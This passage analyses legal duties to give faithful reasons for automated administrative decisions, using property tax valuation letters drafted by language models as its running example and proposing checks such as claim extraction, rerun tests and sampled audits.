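*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, 2025) traces EU law's general duty to give reasons to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and a general principle of law. The duty is meant to let the person affected understand and challenge the decision, and to let a court review it. An authority must therefore "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion" its own reasoning, including the relevant facts, the rules and the considerations that decided the matter. This suggests that the stated reasons must be the actual ones, since an authority can only disclose reasoning it had.

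In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the duty to state reasons as a matter of procedure and the correctness of those reasons as a matter of substance. A valuation letter that gives clear but wrong reasons can therefore pass the procedural test. The owner then has to challenge the reasons themselves, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know they are wrong.

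Pesch notes that the requirements for stated reasons are particularly low when a decision follows a consistent practice. An office that values 12,000 homes by one method could argue that it follows such a practice, so a short standard text is enough. A short text would at least contain fewer claims that could be false.

The EU duty to give reasons binds EU institutions, and the general principle also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. A municipal property tax mostly falls under national law, which varies by country. The German Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that led to its decision, which means its actual reasons. But German tax offices follow a separate code, which requires reasons only as far as the recipient needs them to understand the decision. Under Danish law, the explanation is expected to be truthful.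 The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires a decision to rest on sound reasons, but its wording leaves unclear whether a sound reason found after the decision is enough.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The clearest demand for actual reasons comes from data protection law. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) concerns a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score and the other information showed very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment the phone company had acted on.

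The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether information is meaningful only if the person can find out whether the decision was based on it. The Vienna court reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could give false information.

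An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose: the personal data it used, the formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. It would also have to list scores from the six months before and after, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the explanation for consistency. For a home, a comparable list would contain the recorded characteristics, the valuation model, the feature contributions, any thresholds, and the estimates for other homes.

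The CJEU ruled that the person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons that led to it.

Instead of simply adopting the expert's list, the judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, gives the better option of telling the person how much a change in the data would have changed the result. In the example, the municipality could write that the value would have been €368,000 with 115 square metres. The three sales would fail this test, however well they support the value, because they were not part of the procedure.

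Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's adviser in the case, wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General* that the person should be able to verify that the information was accurate and consistent with the rating. But under the judgment, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule. A municipality that rents its valuation software therefore could not refuse access simply by citing the supplier's trade secrets.

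### Whether the ruling covers a property valuation

The right applies to decisions that use personal data, have legal or similarly significant effects, and are made solely by automated processing. Property tax valuations probably meet the first two conditions. In a 2007 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of a house's value, which they considered personal data when used to determine the owner's tax.

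The third condition is harder. Jak (2018), in *Een black box voor een black box?*, pointed out that automated government decisions are not new, and asked what the GDPR's ban on automated decisions means for them. In Zaltbommel, an appraiser reviews the model's values. Pesch explains that the human's involvement has to be meaningful, not just formal. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where another company relied heavily on it. A court might reason the same way about a model's estimates if an official approves thousands of them in an afternoon, but this is an open question.

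The GDPR right may no longer apply once a person has really reviewed the valuation, even if the value came from the model. Suppose the model sets the value at €400,000, and an appraiser studies the file for ten minutes and leaves it unchanged. Because the human review is real, the owner may have to rely on national law to learn how the model arrived at that value.

### Dutch courts and the data behind the value

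On 17 August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) ruled in a dispute over a property tax valuation (WOZ value) that came wholly or partly from an automated process. If the owner wants to check the choices, data and assumptions in that process, and contest them if necessary, the authority must make them transparent and verifiable. Otherwise, the authority would have an unfair advantage in court, because the owner could not see how it reached the value.

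The duty concerns the actual valuation process, so the municipality in the example could not answer a request about its model by citing three sales. But the duty depends on the owner wanting to check. An owner who finds the three sales convincing will not ask about the floor area, and the municipality can send the letter without disclosing how its model works. The judgment therefore protects suspicious owners much better than those reassured by a plausible letter.

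Access also extends to the documents behind the notice. In another case, a tax inspector had relied on WOZ values, and the lower court thought that the owner could check them because he had the WOZ notices. Hoge Raad (2018) disagreed and held that the inspector had to produce the valuation files, because the inspector had obtained them during the appeal and the owner had explained why they might matter. Such access helps an owner only if the file contains the calculation, since a court can't order an authority to hand over feature contributions that nobody stored.

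An owner may be unable to verify even a faithful reason. A 2023 opinion by an Advocate General, one of the Dutch Supreme Court's independent advisers, concerned a method that values a building at its replacement cost minus deductions for ageing. The method assumes a residual value, the part of the cost that remains at the end of the building's life. Suppose a building would cost €1,000,000 to replace and is halfway through a 50-year life. If the residual value is 20 percent, a simple straight-line deduction is half of €800,000, which leaves €600,000. If it is zero, the deduction leaves €500,000. A letter could truthfully cite the 20 percent, but the owner would still have no way of knowing whether that figure is right.

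In a 2023 opinion, the Advocate General advises investigating whether rules can derive the residual value from objective data in a verifiable way (Parket bij de Hoge Raad, 2023). If they can't, the Advocate General suggests, it may be time to give up and set the value at zero. This goes beyond asking for faithful reasons, because it would remove a factor from the calculation if nobody can substantiate it.

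Two weeks after the Supreme Court's August ruling, the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government, recommended that authorities state in their decisions which algorithms and data they used (Raad van State, 2018). Owners would then receive this information in the letter itself, without having to ask. The recommendation doesn't bind municipalities, though the 2025 regulation on valuation reports moves in the same direction.

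### Reasons supplied afterwards

In a Dutch WOZ case, the court mainly asks whether the municipality has made it plausible that the value is not too high. The municipality may bring new evidence, including sales it did not cite before. Earlier, when an owner files an objection, the municipality must reconsider the whole decision and can improve its reasons. So the three sales may be good evidence in court, even though it was false to say that the value was calculated from them.

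There is a sound argument for this. The tax depends on the value, so an owner whose home is worth €400,000 should not pay less because an official wrote a bad letter. Repeating the whole procedure to reach the same number would waste everyone's time. But the court tests the evidence that the parties present. If neither party knows about the ten extra square metres, the court may rely on the three sales to uphold a value that is €32,000 too high.

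EU institutions have less freedom to supply reasons later. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the CJEU held that an institution must in principle give its reasons with its decision, and that it cannot make up for missing reasons by disclosing them in court.

US federal law has a stricter rule. Under the *Chenery* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court judgments, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds on which the agency acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers of a utility company benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, relying on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. In 1943, the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not consider the other grounds that the Commission's lawyers offered. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for reasons drawn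 from its own experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court confirmed that when a court sends a decision back to an agency, the agency may either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. It may not present new reasons as the original ones.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) almost completely separates the requirement that reasons be adequate from the requirement that they be the actual ones. The Secretary of Commerce said that he wanted to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question earlier and had then looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could support his choice, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason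 was contrived.

US courts seldom go this far. They normally accept an agency's stated reasons without investigating what its officials were thinking, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. The more usual test comes from *State Farm* (1983), which *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) cites as the leading case. Under this test, the agency must give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found with its choice. An explanation that cites three well-chosen sales could meet this standard.

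*Chenery* applies to federal agencies, whereas county assessors set property values under state law. In Illinois, the Property Tax Appeal Board hears Cook County appeals afresh, weighing the parties' evidence without presuming that the assessor was right. As in the Netherlands, the main question is what the home is worth. An owner in Chicago who proves that the assessor's letter gave a false reason must still show that the value is wrong.

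### The EU AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to help, since it gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This again requires actual reasons, at least regarding the system's role.

But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or select job applicants, but not systems that value property for tax. The Act's preamble states that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas already on it, and taxation is not one of them.

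Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right under Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Neither date affects an owner with a question about a valuation.

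The high-risk list also does not cover a program just because it writes explanations for an authority. *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, by Pasquale and Malgieri, points out this gap in the 2021 proposal for the Act, which would have covered a system that scores benefit claims but not a language model that explains the scores.

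### Text that nobody thought through

Two cases raise the question of whether the text reflects any thinking by a decision-maker, which is more basic than the earlier question of whether the stated reasons match the decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed tax and interest. A tax official entered data into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. The taxpayer borrowed money and paid the lump sum. The tax office later demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

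Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that no official had reached. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the meaning of "decision" has to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on what the government tells them in such a letter.

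The case concerned a decision rather than the reasons for one, but it also matters for generated letters. Suppose a language model drafts a letter telling the owner in the example that the municipality has lowered the value to €368,000, but the official who sends it has made no such decision. On the majority's reasoning, the value has not changed, and the owner may have missed the deadline to object. Other legal systems may better protect an owner who relies on such a letter.

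In the Quebec case *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026), by contrast, the lack of the decision-maker's own thought made the outcome invalid. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, an article on the Canadian law blog Administrative Law Matters, recounts that an arbitrator issued a decision with significant parts generated by AI. The only authorities he relied on were articles and judgments that did not exist, and they were central to his legal analysis. Judge Sheehan quashed the decision because parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide.

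The judge accepted that decision-makers may get drafting help from clerks and colleagues, provided that they decide for themselves. He also accepted that a decision might stand if the errors were peripheral. Administrative Law Matters suggests that the judgment offers a method for later cases, in which a court could require a decision-maker whose text shows signs of generative AI to explain how they used it, including the prompts.

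This was a private arbitration, so it doesn't directly govern public authorities. The case also depended on errors that anyone could find by looking up a citation. But a letter about the three sales gives correct addresses and prices, so a judge who reads it has no reason to ask for the prompt.

An older Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, offers a closer comparison to a letter from a public authority. A minister deciding whether to protect an Aboriginal site had to consider people's representations but relied on a summary. Pasquale quotes two of the judges, who held that the minister had to know what the representations said and form his own view of them. Staff could help him find the facts, but he could not just adopt their assessment. Pasquale would apply this to language models, though he concedes that a minister can't read every page when there are more than 700.

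By that standard, an official who relies on a language model's summary to answer an objection takes a risk, because the summary may leave out the owner's mention of the floor area. However, *Tickner* concerned a minister's specific statutory duty, and a duty to consider the owner's arguments does not require an official to describe the valuation model correctly. An official could read the whole objection carefully and still send a letter that gives the wrong reason.

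### Whether generated reasons can count as reasons

Scholars disagree about what a language model may contribute to stated reasons. Administrative Law Matters is the most optimistic, arguing that a model can make reasons "more justified, transparent and intelligible" than an unaided person could. An official with forty objections to answer may write only that the value agrees with the market. With a language model, she could turn her notes into a letter that answers each of the owner's arguments in plain words. The blog adds that the person must still make the decision, a condition the Quebec arbitrator failed to meet.

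Pasquale and Malgieri argue for keeping generated text out of such decisions entirely. They consider a system that scores disability claims by the words in them. The ability to walk might subtract 50 points from an applicant's score, or only 25 if the file mentions a walker, and 100 points might be enough for benefits. A large system would have so many exceptions that nobody could explain a score. A language model could then supply a fluent rationale patterned on earlier decisions. The applicant would receive what they call "misleading post hoc constructs", and would waste an appeal on arguments that had nothing to do with the score.

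They also value writing out the reasons because it can expose mistakes. A judge who tries to explain why a claim fails may discover that the law doesn't support that conclusion and change the outcome. If a program writes the opinion, its good arguments for the judge's first impression can hide the problem. An appraiser who has to explain a value of €400,000 may likewise notice an error in the floor area.

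Their remedy, more practical than a simple ban, is to let the scoring system grant clearly deserving claims without individual reasons, relying instead on audits and the possibility of a human decision. Giving no reason would be better than inventing one, but they would not extend this to refusals or, presumably, to a tax bill, which burdens the person who gets it.

Part of Pasquale and Malgieri's argument is that a program that predicts the next word can't reliably identify the grounds of a decision. This is right for a model that receives only the outcome. But the best model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested had the SHAP values, and it got the direction of features' effects right nearly every time. This suggests that a system's access to the grounds matters at least as much as how it produces words.

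There is also a case for leaving the legal standard as it is. The law requires an official to connect the facts with the rules, so that the citizen can challenge the result and a court can review it. It does not require her to describe her brain activity or upbringing, although both influenced her decision. If a decision meets that standard, it should not matter whether a person or a program drafted it. Keeping one standard for both also means that the authority stays fully responsible and can't use its software as an excuse. Raad van State's *Digitalisering* includes a chapter on the "toolbox" that administrative courts already have for decisions made with algorithms.

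On this view, an office could have an official and a program each draft a decision in the same case, then let a senior colleague issue the more convincing draft without knowing who wrote it. This may work well for a dispute about whether an illness counts as serious, since the best argument is often the best reason. But for a valuation letter, it would reward persuasiveness over faithfulness to the valuation model, because a draft citing three nearby sales will probably seem more convincing than one listing how much each feature contributed to the value.

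The comparison with neurons also fits a valuation badly, because the details it treats as irrelevant are the ones the owner wants to contest. Nobody can trace a human judgment to a faulty brain cell, but the 125 square metres are recorded in a file. The owner can correct the figure, and the municipality can run the model again with the right number.

Pesch takes a middle position. She accepts that the reasons in a generated decision always differ from what made the language model produce it. If nobody is meaningfully involved, such reasons cannot fulfil the duty to give reasons. But if an official thoroughly checks the draft and agrees with it, the official adopts its reasons, even without changing a word, and the language model has only made the decision ready sooner.

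In her example, an authority fines a company for breaking data protection law because it lacked valid consent, and it lacked valid consent because the box on its website was already ticked. A language model may write this explanation only because such phrases often occur together. But an official can check each step against the file and the law, and if the steps hold, they become the official's own grounds for the fine.

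Pesch acknowledges that a convincing draft tempts officials to sign without much thought, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether they did. She recommends testing any system with the officials who will use it, and mentions planting errors in drafts as a possible way to keep them alert. Pasquale is less hopeful. He doubts that referees in Nevada will do much real thinking about the unemployment benefits rulings they sign, because the state plans to use generative AI to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. He also cites a legal scholar's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", since rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove.

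Some of this disagreement is about facts, and experiments testing whether real officials catch planted errors could narrow it. If officials caught nearly all of the errors, Pesch's conditions would be realistic. Pasquale would still object, whatever the error rate, because he thinks a decision should reflect a person's engagement with someone else's situation.

For valuation letters, it matters more whether a reason states a judgment or describes a calculation. An official can adopt a judgment such as "€400,000 is a fair value, given these three sales." If she has examined the sales and agrees, this is now her reason for maintaining the value. She cannot adopt "we based the value on these three sales" in the same way, because it describes a calculation that has already taken place, and her agreement doesn't make the description true. Pesch's own argument has this limit, since she recommends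 systems based solely on language models partly because adding another opaque model could make decisions harder to verify. Using a valuation model to set the value and a language model to write the letter is such a combination.

An official could still sign a letter that gives both the model's reasons and her own, if it states them separately: "The model calculated €400,000, mainly from a recorded floor area of 125 square metres. I compared this with three nearby sales and consider it reasonable." She can vouch for the second sentence herself, but she needs the model's output to support the first. An owner who reads the first sentence knows to measure the floor area.

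## How a letter can be checked against the valuation model

An office that keeps the valuation model's output for each home can check the reasons in a letter before sending it. A program can do much of this checking without an official's judgement, by comparing the reasons with the stored figures.

Suppose a language model drafts this letter to the owner of the Dutch home whose WOZ value rose by €46,500:

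> The value of your home has risen from €300,000 to €346,500. Prices per square metre rose by 5 percent, and this is the main reason for the increase. We also based the value on the sale of 14 Kerkstraat, a similar home that sold for €352,000.

The 5 percent is correct, but about two thirds of the rise came from correcting the recorded floor area from 100 to 110 square metres, which the letter doesn't mention. The house at 14 Kerkstraat did sell for €352,000, but the sale had no weight in the valuation.

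To find these faults, the office needs a valuation record, which holds the inputs, model version, estimate, feature contributions and later manual changes for one property.

| Entry | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 m² | 110 m² (corrected) |
| Price per square metre | €3,000 | €3,150 |
| Sales behind that price | Ten, listed with weights | Twelve, listed with weights (14 Kerkstraat not among them) |
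| Estimate | €300,000 | €346,500 |
| Manual change after the model ran | None | None |

The record also shows that €15,000 to €16,500 of the rise came from the market and €30,000 to €31,500 from the floor area, depending on which is calculated first.

### Fixed text with data slots

The office can prevent some faults by not letting the language model write about causes. Officials write those sentences in advance, and a program fills the slots from the valuation record:

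> Your value rose by [amount]. The largest cause was [cause], which accounts for about [share] of the rise.

For this home, the program sorts the contributions, finds that floor area ranks first in either order, and fills in "the correction of your floor area from 100 to 110 square metres" and "two thirds". If the ranking depended on the order, the program would have to use a different sentence, one that doesn't name a largest cause.

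With this text, the letter could not have given the market as the main reason. It would also have mentioned the floor area, if somebody had thought to include corrections among the possible causes. The sale of 14 Kerkstraat could still appear if the slot for sales draws on a search tool for similar homes rather than the list of weights.

Templates are stiff, which is a common objection to them, and they can't respond to an owner who writes two pages about a mill. They also get complicated. With eight possible causes, each of which can raise the value, lower it or play no part, there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 combinations, and nobody will proofread them all. But it is less clear that owners find a template harder to understand than a letter from a language model, because the survey in which written stories did better than SHAP plots did not include a template.

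A compromise is to let the language model answer the owner's arguments while the program inserts, unchanged, the sentences about the causes of the valuation. The language model's text can still mention a cause, for example in a friendly remark about the neighbourhood's popularity, so it needs a separate check.

### Comparing each claim with the record

For text that a language model wrote freely, the office can proceed in three steps:

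1. A second language model lists every claim about the valuation, with its subject, direction, importance and any figures. It also marks whether the letter presents the subject as a cause of the value.
2. A program looks up each claim in the valuation record.
3. The program reports every claim that contradicts the record or has no entry there.

| Claim in the sample letter | Valuation record | Result |
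|---|---|---|
| Prices per square metre rose by 5 percent | €3,000 to €3,150 | Match |
| The market was the main cause | Floor area contributed more in either order | Contradiction |
| 14 Kerkstraat helped to set the value | Not among the twelve sales | No entry |

The mark for causes is essential because without it, the second language model might list only the true statement that 14 Kerkstraat sold for €352,000. This check can't find the omitted floor area, because the omission produces no row in the table.

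An ordinary program is a sensible choice for the comparison, rather than a language model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which language models judged general qualities of a text much as people did but were weaker at verifying numbers.

The program can also check whether the amounts add up. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to estimate how much advanced mathematics courses affect a student's chance of going to college, and to explain each estimate. Their audit requires that the baseline, the contributions and a residual add up to the estimate, and that the text state the residual. On data about American students, 98.8 percent of the explanations passed.

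For the sample letter, the sum is

300,000 + 15,000 + residual = 346,500

A 5 percent rise adds €15,000 to last year's value. This leaves a residual of €31,500, about twice the amount the letter explains. The office can tell from the residual that the letter omits something large, but not what it is.

### A system that writes, checks and revises

He and Martens use the comparison to correct drafts automatically. In their system, one language model writes an explanation of a prediction from a SHAP table, covering the four most important features. A second model extracts the claims, and a program compares them with the table. The first model then receives the errors and revises the text. This repeats until the program finds no errors or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

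In the simplest version they tried, the writing model is told only which feature has an error in rank, sign or value. In another, a program adds instructions for correcting the error, such as turning a positive influence into a negative one. A third version adds a language model that suggests ways to make the text flow better.

Each version started from the same 100 texts about students, football matches, credit, diabetes and strokes. He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave more room for improvement, and about 30 of its texts contained errors. The table shows the rank accuracy in the version with instructions, then the number of texts in which each version still reported errors after two revisions.

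| Language model | Rank accuracy at the start, after one revision and after two | Errors listed only | With instructions | With instructions and style advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5%, 96.0%, 96.0% | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 88.5%, 95.7%, 96.8% | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.2%, 97.0%, 97.8% | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.7%, 95.5%, 98.0% | 21 | 5 | 41 |
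| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7%, 91.2%, 93.0% | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Most of the improvement came with the first revision. With instructions, sign accuracy rose from 94–96 percent to 98–100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did well with just a list of errors, probably because they went back to the SHAP table in the prompt. The other three models needed instructions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told only that the value for savings was wrong, and it never found the right one.

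The style advice did harm because it included suggestions to group all the positive factors together, which loses the order of importance, and sometimes to reverse the direction of a factor's influence to agree with common sense. An official who asks a language model to polish a letter after the check could introduce the same errors, so the check has to come after the last edit.

The experiment also supports the objection that the checker makes mistakes. The five models have different starting accuracies in the table even though they read the same texts. When He and Martens allowed nine revisions, the system still reported errors in 27 of 500 texts. They read these and concluded that 23 were arguably correct and that the extracting model had misread them. It is hard to say, for instance, whether a feature that "slightly" improved a team's chances ranks above one that gave a "minor" boost.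 In the other four, the problem was the revision instructions. One such text had its features in the right order but introduced the least important of them with "most critically", and the program told the writing model to move sentences that were already in the right place.

Having all five models extract the information and vote on it improved results for most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's simplest version went from three reported failures to one. But DeepSeek, the best at extracting information from difficult texts, did worse in some versions because weaker models outvoted it. In 4 of the 18 votes that produced a wrong answer, all five models had misread the text.

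Each false alarm takes up a few minutes of an official's time. Passing a faulty letter is worse, but He and Martens deliberately left such cases out of their study, considering them rare because an earlier validation had found none. The 90 percent reduction therefore covers only errors that the checker could detect, which were also the errors it flagged for the writing model to fix. Planting errors in the texts would show how many the checker misses.

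Suppose 100 of 1,000 letters are faulty, and the checker flags 90 of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Officials then have to look at 135 letters, a third of which are correct. The other 10 faulty letters go out with the office's approval. They make up 1.2 percent of the 865 letters that passed, a large improvement on the 10 percent that were faulty before the check.

He and Martens count a missing value as correct, which matters for tax letters because a text that mentions "many" absences scores as well as one that gives the number. Length matters too, because longer explanations are harder to get right. With eight features instead of four, GPT-5's rank accuracy after two revisions was 82.9 percent. Running all five versions on the 100 texts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost €10.70, or about two cents per text and version, so cost is hardly an obstacle.

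If the system received the sample letter and a table of contributions to the rise, it would report that the letter ranks the market wrongly, and the writing model would probably put the floor area first. The system would not flag the mention of 14 Kerkstraat, because it doesn't check sales.

### A rule against leaving out causes

The omitted floor area calls for a completeness rule. The letter has to name every cause whose share of the change exceeds a threshold that the office sets in advance, say 20 percent. The share of cause i is

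share<sub>i</sub> = |φ<sub>i</sub>| / Σ<sub>j</sub> |φ<sub>j</sub>|

where φ<sub>i</sub> is its contribution and the vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't count. With the average contributions from both orders, the floor area has a share of 30,750 / 46,500 = 66 percent and the market 34 percent. The letter has to name both, and the sample letter fails.

Ignoring the signs matters when causes offset each other. If the municipality had corrected the floor area to 95 square metres, the market would have added €14,625 and the correction would have subtracted €15,375, for a net change of −€750. As percentages of that net change, the two contributions would be −1,950 and 2,050 percent. The formula gives 49 and 51 percent, so the letter has to name both causes even though the value hardly changed.

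When a valuation has many small causes, the rule could let a letter leave out all of them, as with ten causes that each have a 10 percent share. The office can prevent this by also requiring the named causes to add up to at least 80 percent. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, use a measure of this kind, which they call SHAP-mass coverage, for explanations of heart failure patients' risk of dying in hospital.

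The office also has to decide how specific a letter must be to count as naming a cause. If the home's recorded area increased by ten square metres, "We updated the information about your home" would be too vague. Requiring the letter to state the old and new figures prevents this.

A letter can pass the rule and still misstate how much each cause mattered. It could state that floor area played a small part and the market a large one when the reverse was true in the model. This fault is realistic, since Van den Bulck and colleagues found that most ranking errors had the right features in the wrong order.

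### The rerun test

The checks so far compare the letter with stored contributions. In a rerun test, the office changes one input, runs the stored valuation model again and compares the result with the letter. The effect of input j is

effect<sub>j</sub> = f(x) − f(x with input j changed)

where f is the model and x the home's record. The first run should change nothing. If it doesn't return €346,500, the office has the wrong version of the model, or somebody changed the value after the model ran.

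The office tests the effect of the floor area by putting back the old figure of 100 square metres. The model then returns €315,000 instead of €346,500, so the effect is €31,500. The office tests the effect of the market by applying last year's price per square metre to this year's floor area. This gives €330,000, an effect of €16,500, so the letter's claim about the main cause is wrong. To test the sale of 14 Kerkstraat, the office can raise its price by €10,000 and recalculate the price per square metre from the twelve sales. The estimate stays at €346,500.

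The test starts from the claims in the letter, so it doesn't check inputs the letter leaves out, such as floor area. To check for omissions, the office can use the valuation record to find which inputs changed since last year and rerun the model for each of them.

The two effects add up to €48,000, which is €1,500 more than the rise, because each includes the whole interaction between area and price. The interaction makes little difference here, but in other cases it can hide a cause completely. Suppose a model subtracts a single €6,000 for noise if a home is near a railway, a busy road or both. For a home near both, removing either one alone leaves the estimate unchanged, so the office would wrongly reject a letter that said noise had lowered the value.

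It can find the problem by changing both inputs together:

interaction<sub>jk</sub> = effect<sub>jk</sub> − effect<sub>j</sub> − effect<sub>k</sub>

Here effect<sub>jk</sub> is the effect of changing both. For the noise, the interaction is −6,000 − 0 − 0 = −€6,000, so the entire deduction depends on the combination. For the floor area and the market, it is 46,500 − 31,500 − 16,500 = −€1,500. With 100 characteristics there are 4,950 pairs, but the office only needs to check pairs among the characteristics that the letter names or that have changed. Checking pairs can still miss three-way interactions.

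The changes should also be realistic. Last year's entry is usually a good choice, and so is the figure the owner claims is right.

The office can run a similar test on the writing program before using it. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of a model that predicts how well substances dissolve, had a language model explain predictions from the trained model and from a version with random settings. If the language model were relying only on general knowledge of chemistry, the two sets of explanations would be similar. They agreed very little in the 30 cases. This shows that the explanations depended on the model's output, but not that they were strictly faithful, as the paper claims. A language model could follow most of a scrambled table and still reverse the one sign in a real table that conflicts with its general knowledge.

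### A sampled audit

Even an office with many automatic checks needs to know how many faulty letters get through. To find out, it can draw a random sample of sent letters and give each one to an official who has the valuation record and can rerun the model.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no faulty letter in a random sample of n is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below p, the office needs a sample for which this chance is at most 5 percent:

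n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This is roughly 3/p.

| Error rate the office wants to rule out | Letters to check, if none is faulty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If the official finds one faulty letter among the 299, the office can only conclude that the rate of faulty letters is below about 1.6 percent. To allow for one faulty letter and still show that the rate is below 1 percent, the office would need to plan an audit of 473 letters.

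These numbers hold only if the official recognises every faulty letter. If the official catches only 80 percent of them, a true error rate of 1 percent appears as 0.8 percent, and the office needs to check 373 letters without finding a fault.

A small municipality gets too few objections for sampling the replies to make sense. Zaltbommel's rate of 2.37 percent on about 12,000 homes gives roughly 280 objections a year, so the municipality would do better to check every reply. For 12,000 automatically written explanations, a sample of 299 is manageable, but the owner in the example has only a 2.5 percent chance that his letter is in it. The audit can therefore show the office that its system needs repair, but it will rarely catch the error in an individual owner's letter.

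### What to store when the value is set

These checks depend on a record the office made at the time. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, advise organisations to keep a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and version for each decision, along with timestamps and any manual steps. They insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to differ from the official procedure. They also warn against storing everything, since too much data creates privacy risks and makes it hard for a reviewer to find what matters.

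Manual changes are the hardest part to record well, because no program produces the reason for them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions for the record of a decision that neither inspection nor the mechanical use of an agreed rule can settle. Suppose that after the model has returned €346,500, an appraiser lowers the value to €340,000 because of cracks in the foundation. The questions, slightly reworded, could have these answers:

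| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The appraiser proposed €340,000 |
| Why was this not already settled? | The model has no data on foundations |
| On what material does the decision rest? | The model's estimate, photographs, a repair quote of €6,500 |
| Who decided? | The senior appraiser, by name |
| Under which rule, and how applied? | Deduct documented repair costs that the model ignores |
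| What was the result, and how long does it hold? | €340,000, for this tax year |
| What does the result not establish? | That the house is unsafe, or that next year's value will include the deduction |
| What must remain true? | The damage existed on the valuation date |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The model's part, yes; the appraiser's judgement of the damage, no |
| How can someone challenge it? | By objection within six weeks, for example with another quote |

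Brandes treats a model's output as evidence and calls for a separate statement of who adopted it and under which rule. A letter about this home needs the same separation. The contributions of the floor area and the market add up to €46,500, but the value rose by only €40,000. Without the entry for the foundation, a language model drafting the letter would have to make up a reason for the €6,500 difference or leave it unexplained.

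The office should make the record when it sets the value. Brandes argues that a reader can't tell whether a record written later is accurate or a rationalisation, and one of his automatic checks rejects records created more than 24 hours after the decision.

Such checks have narrow limits. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, each version with one defect. Checking only the format caught the 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. Because Brandes designed both the records and the defects, these numbers don't estimate how well the checks would work in an office. His examples from practice are more informative. Of 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for removing or restricting something, 18 had no free text explaining why the rule applied to the item. One had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts.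 An office that makes "reason for manual change" a required field should likewise expect some uninformative entries, such as "correction".

### When the record is wrong

A letter can match the valuation record even when the record misdescribes the model. He and Martens state that they assume the SHAP table is right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this assumption for features inside a language model by changing the features and observing the effect. The size of the SHAP values correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), and there was no significant agreement on direction. Valuing houses is a different task, and for a price list like the one in the example, the contributions follow directly from the calculation. The concern that SHAP values may misdescribe the model is more serious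 for boosted trees. It is the best argument for the rerun test, which uses the model's response to a change instead of a description of the model.

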